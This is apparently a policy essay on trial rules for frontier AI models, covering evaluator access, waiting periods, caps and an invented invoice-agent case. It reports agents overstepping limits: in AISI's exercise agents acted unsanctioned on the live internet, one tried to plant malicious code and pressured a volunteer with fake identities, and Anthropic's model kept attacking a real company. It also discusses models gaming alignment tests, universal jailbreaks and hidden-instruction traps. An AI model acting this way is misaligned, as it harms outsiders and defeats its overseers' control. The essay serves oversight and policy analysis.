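AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a later incident at AISI itself, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no agent broke out of its test environment. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but by then it had lasted up to three days.

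Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 250 runs would have had roughly a 1% chance of including such a run. AISI's rate of 8% per run is about 1,900 times higher than one in 23,500. The two sets of models overlapped, but AISI's agents had open internet access and a very hard task, and in some runs faulty instructions suggested that no permitted solution existed. A regulator could learn little from either rate about a product with different tools and tasks.

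All these cases share a feature with road trials. The people at risk had not joined anything, and counting participants would have missed them.

### Copies that fail together

Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the same exercise, in which the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In all four, the model attacked the real company, recognised at some point that its target was real, and carried on. Four people given that exercise might well have behaved differently from one another.

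Copies of a frontier model share the same weaknesses, just as driverless cars in a fleet share a fault spread by a software update, but a customer of a frontier model can create new copies at will. If 20 businesses join a trial and each runs 5,000 agents, the trial has 100,000 copies with the same weaknesses. Even a low cap on participants would do very little to limit the number of copies.

Copies can also influence one another. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The arithmetic for rare harms assumes that each use is independent, but here one run made later runs more likely to go wrong.

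### Does the AI Act reach inside the laboratory?

The European Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 2 August, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. Makers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. These risks include loss of control and cyber attacks (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

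In October the AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), such requests cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

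As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month or in January, and that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption seems easier to claim for a prototype that nobody planned to sell than for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

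The EU's rules require a firm that tests a hiring tool on 200 volunteers to have an approved plan and the volunteers' informed consent. If the lawyers are right, a laboratory that tests a model's hacking ability might need neither, although its mistakes can affect organisations that have never heard of the test.

### Safe because they can't do much

Frontier developers use their own agents for research and engineering, often before customers can use the model. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot assessment of the risks from such agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

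An agent that has done no harm may be safe only because it can't do much, and that can change with the next version. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks in a trial and never disables the software that monitors it. Its training may have made it reliable, in which case the next version may be reliable too. But it would have the same record if it didn't know how to disable the software, and then the record would be little evidence of how a version that does know would behave.

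Abilities can also appear suddenly. According to the blog post that accompanied AISI's December results, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run.

It would help if more capable models reliably behaved better, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic saw some sign of improvement: the newest of its three models stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, while the oldest continued. Anthropic cautioned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. AISI has since found that GPT-6 Astra carries out such unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

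### The case for user caps

The opposing view is that this has little to do with how most people use frontier AI. The trials under way in Britain, for example, involve credit-score insights and summaries of patient records. The main risk in such services is that the system gives someone wrong information, and a cap on customers limits that harm however new the model is.

The evidence from 2026 gives this view some support. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. AISI says the conditions of its own incident were unlike those in which the public uses frontier models, and it had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The safeguards were also off in the Zero Energy test.

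However, safeguards can fail. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The method worked against the best-defended systems. Anthropic was also judging its own product when it gave its assurance.

A better argument for user caps is that a trial is responsible only for the risk it adds. If a bank tests an adviser built on a public model with 500 customers, a hacker gains nothing from the trial, because anyone can already use that model. The cap then contains nearly all the added risk, provided the adviser can't move money or send messages to people outside the trial.

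This argument doesn't work for a trial that is the first outside use of a new frontier model, or that gives agents new tools or access, because the trial itself creates the opportunity for an attack or an escape. By the time the trial admits its first customer, the developer may also have been running the model internally for months, as OpenAI and Anthropic were when their agents reached other organisations' systems.

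## What trial rules could fit frontier AI?

Frontier developers already restrict new models in ways that resemble a sandbox, though they rarely use the word. In most of these arrangements, the company supervises itself or chooses its supervisor, so it matters a great deal who can stop the trial and who may publish what happened in it.

### Trials without the name

Developers often release a model to selected users first. From June 2020 to November 2021, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only to customers it admitted from a waiting list. After the GPT-4o failure, it promised to give volunteers early access to some new versions. In such a release, the company picks the users, decides which results are bad enough to act on and which of its findings to publish, and can withdraw the model whenever it likes.

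The company may also judge how dangerous the model is. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, a rating it had never given a model before. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote that definition and decided that Astra met it. It was candid about the result, but a company with a product to launch has a reason to set the threshold too high.

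In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR, an independent evaluator, had begun work with access much like an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto those reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

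Redactions can remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what it had left out, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

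METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The published disagreement suggests that these ties have not silenced METR, but Gyges is right about authority, because an evaluator that can only publish depends on others to act.

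### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of that. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, for example. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

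*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for six weeks of work by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, on how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

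The restriction on internal models is serious because it would have covered the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Under these terms, Transluce could have warned the committee about the prototype but could not have published its own results.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

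METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

### Waiting periods and promised audits

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into making models more capable, its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A wait is useful only if somebody tests the model during it and can act on the result. Fourteen days would have been long enough to notice the agents that misbehaved at AISI, but not to detect Anthropic's own earliest incident, which took the company about three months to find.

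The audits promised under the White House accord are less developed. Six companies signed the accord in September 2026, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dated commitments Stan lists include no duty to publish an audit and no power to halt a release.

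| Arrangement | Who can stop the trial | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Release to selected users | The company | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | The assessors, with limits that vary |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Audits under the accord | The company | No stated duty to publish |

People outside frontier AI developers have gained some power to publish but almost none to stop what the developers do. By contrast, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could take Waymo's cars off the freeway without the company's agreement.

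### Proposals for legal control

Anthropic has asked for binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. It also reports his argument that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that developers should also publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of those reports. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposed penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

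A government can have the legal power to test a model without the power to stop its release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require a government body to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. If the body missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The EU's rule on testing outside a sandbox has a similar weakness, since 30 days without an official response can count as approval. The Institute also notes that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

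In November, Amodei set out principles for a wider law. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and host embedded evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

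The waiting period suits models released in large, separate steps, but it is much harder to apply to a model that learns continually. Suppose the law defined "much stronger" as a gain of ten points on some scale of ability, and a developer's weekly updates each added half a point. No single update would trigger the wait, but after 20 weeks the model would be ten points stronger. Regulators would therefore have to measure the gain since the last version they reviewed. Medical devices raise the same problem, because small declines can add up when a device is compared only with its latest version.

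### Who would gain from such rules?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture.

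The accusation is more convincing for some parts of the plan than for others. A waiting period hurts the leading company most, because its rivals can catch up while it waits. Expensive tests hurt smaller companies most. If the evidence for a trial costs £2 million, that is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns £10 billion and 20% for one that earns £10 million. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei arguing that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would presumably ask for that protection.

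A law could spare small firms by covering only the most capable models. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules elsewhere, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would last longer than a list of five companies, since some open models are only months behind those companies' models.

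Trial rules are also harder to apply to open models, because once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't limit the number of users, switch off a tool or recall a bad version. The developer could run a capped trial on its own servers first, but publishing the weights would end the trial irreversibly. Requiring such a trial would burden open developers more than closed ones, because open developers would have to prove more before release. That seems fair for models with dangerous abilities but hard to justify for the many that have none.

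The most serious objection is that any live trial of a very capable model may be too dangerous. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to pass them. If Cotra is right, a regulator can't calculate the trial's risk beforehand, and a cap on users would make the trial seem safer than it is. The regulator can still try to limit what the model can access, and refuse the trial if that isn't possible.

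### An invented case: agents that learn every week

The following case and its numbers are invented to show how the rules would fit together. A frontier developer sells small businesses AI agents that read invoices, match them to bank records and prepare payments. Every week, the developer trains the model on the agents' logs and the business owners' corrections, then releases a new version. The developer applies for a 26-week trial with 200 businesses.

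When an owner approves a payment, the log records it as correct. If owners get used to the agents and stop checking, the model's mistakes enter its training data as examples of good work. So the regulator has an accountant check a random 200 of the roughly 10,000 payments each week, and the developer must correct the logs before training on them.

**Entry evidence.** An outside evaluator first tests the model with its safeguards off, using at least as much computing power as a customer could buy in the trial. If the model could break into a well-defended network, the trial doesn't start until the developer has shown that the agents can't reach one and that the model's weights are secure against theft. The evaluator also makes ten deliberately faulty updates without telling the developer what is wrong with them, and the developer's tests must reject all ten. Even then, the tests' true detection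 rate could be as low as 74%, so they might still miss other faults.

**Caps.** In the first eight weeks, the owner sends every payment. After that, an agent may send up to £1,000 a week for each business, only to suppliers the business has paid before. If every permitted payment went wrong for the remaining 18 weeks, the direct loss would be £3.6 million. The agents can use a short list of banking and accounting services but not the open internet, and they can't create accounts or start other agents. At most 400 copies may run at once. The developer's staff must keep to the same permissions when they use the model, or apply for a separate permit.

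**Updates.** Before each release, the evaluator runs the new version on 10,000 test invoices and 3,000 traps, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details. Its error rate on the invoices may be at most half a percentage point above the original version's, and at most half a percentage point above that of the best version so far. It must avoid every trap. The pass marks stay fixed, but the evaluator draws fresh traps every week so that the developer can't train the model on them.

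This is strict, because a version that fell for one trap in 10,000 would fail about 26% of the time. An otherwise good developer could expect to lose about seven of its 26 updates. After each failure, the businesses would keep the previous version for another week, which seems a minor drawback when the product handles money.

Every four weeks the evaluator also repeats the tests of dangerous abilities and compares the results with those at entry. If these abilities have increased by more than an agreed amount, the model stops learning until the regulator has reviewed it.

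**Stopping rules.** All copies pause if an agent gets into a system outside the permitted list, even if it does no damage. They also pause if the logs have a gap that the developer can't explain within a day. Either the regulator or the evaluator can order a pause, but only the regulator can lift one. Staff who helped the developer prepare its application take no part in that decision.

**Compensation.** The developer carries £5 million of insurance during the trial and for 12 months afterwards. Customers and outsiders can claim for direct losses without proving that the developer was careless. This goes further than Amodei's proposal, which would base liability on a failure to take reasonable care. The stricter rule protects outsiders because someone whose computer an agent has damaged never agreed to the trial and would struggle to show what went wrong inside the model.

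**Exit.** When the trial ends, the businesses keep a frozen copy of the version with the most evidence behind it, and the developer can't add customers until the regulator decides on a full licence. Even if all 26 updates turned out well, as many as 11% of updates made this way could still be bad. Bringing that figure below 5% would take 59 good updates in a row, or about 14 months of weekly releases. The model could keep learning under supervision until then.

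### Where the rules come from

Most of these rules adapt something regulators already do. The right-hand column lists what was missing from the finance, medicine and vehicle trials described earlier.

| Rule in the invented case | Closest precedent | What had no precedent in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Utah's exclusion of drugs that people may abuse | Tests with safeguards off |
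| Faulty updates at entry | The test protocol in a plan for changing a medical device | Proof that the tests catch bad updates |
| Limits on users and money | Australia's caps of A$10,000 and A$5 million | None needed |
| Limits on permissions | California's limits on where and when cars may drive | Limits on creating accounts or other agents |
| Limits on copies and internal use | Cruise's reduced fleet and California's testing permits | Copies that a customer can make at will |
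| Weekly test | The FDA's advance approval of planned changes | Secret traps held by an outsider |
| Automatic pause | Utah's return to full human review after a severe event | A pause because logs are missing |
| Insurance | California's $5 million and Australia's 12 months of later cover | Cover for a catastrophe |
| Frozen exit | Britain's restricted licence, which a firm applies to widen | A product still learning at the deadline |

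The precedents are weakest for threats that come from the model's abilities. Trial rules for cars and prescription renewals didn't have to address a system that could copy itself or help a user attack a hospital.

### A slow decline

Suppose the original version makes mistakes on 2% of invoices and each update raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the evaluator compared each version only with the one before it, all 26 updates could pass and the error rate would reach 4.6%. Under the invented rules, the sixth update would exceed the original error rate by more than the permitted half point. Random variation might hide this for a week or two, but the eighth update would have about a 92% chance of failing.

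The test would miss a decline that affected only new kinds of invoice, but the accountant's weekly sample might find it. If the true rate of bad payments rose from 2% to 5%, the accountant would expect ten rather than four in a sample of 200. The evaluator could then add similar invoices to the test and run the original version of the system on them too, to keep the comparison fair.

### A single catastrophic misuse

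The rules offer much less protection against a single customer who wants to attack somebody. Suppose each of the 200 businesses has a one in 1,000 chance of being a front for an attacker. The chance that at least one of them is a front is then about 18%. If such an attacker had a 1% chance of getting past the permissions, the trial would have about a 0.18% chance of enabling an attack. At £1 billion of damage per attack, the expected loss would be about £1.8 million, but the insurance would cover only 0.5% of the damage from an attack.

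Nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure, and Cotra argues that current science can't determine the right one. The limit on payments doesn't help, because the attacker isn't after them. The stopping rule may come too late, since a break-in can take only a few hours. None of the caps would restrict a thief who stole the weights.

The entry test is therefore the only part of the design that directly addresses this risk, and it does so mostly by keeping the model out of the trial. For office accounts, a weaker model would be the sensible choice. A developer that insists on using its most capable model should have to explain what the extra ability is for.

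### A firm that hides an incident

Suppose an agent gets into a supplier's computer system and the developer's staff decide not to report it. California depended on Cruise for the most important evidence about Cruise's accident. In the hypothetical trial, the agents' logs go straight to a store that the evaluator controls and the developer can't edit. The evaluator may also talk to any employee without the developer's approval. By contrast, NPR reports that Apollo's staff at OpenAI must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on its approved list.

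If admitting the incident would cost the developer £20 million in lost business and hiding it carries a 10% chance of being caught, a fine has to exceed £200 million before admitting it is cheaper on average. If better access raises that chance to 50%, a fine above £40 million is enough. This is a good reason to combine embedded evaluators with the revenue-linked fines in Anthropic's proposal, since a fixed fine that would ruin a small firm might not deter a very large one.

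The logs cover only the computers that produce them, so a developer could still run a copy of the model elsewhere. To check for this, the evaluator could compare the logs with the developer's total computing use. If the logs accounted for 97% of it, the other 3% might be a measurement error or an unmonitored agent. The evaluator would need permission to inspect the machines to find out which.
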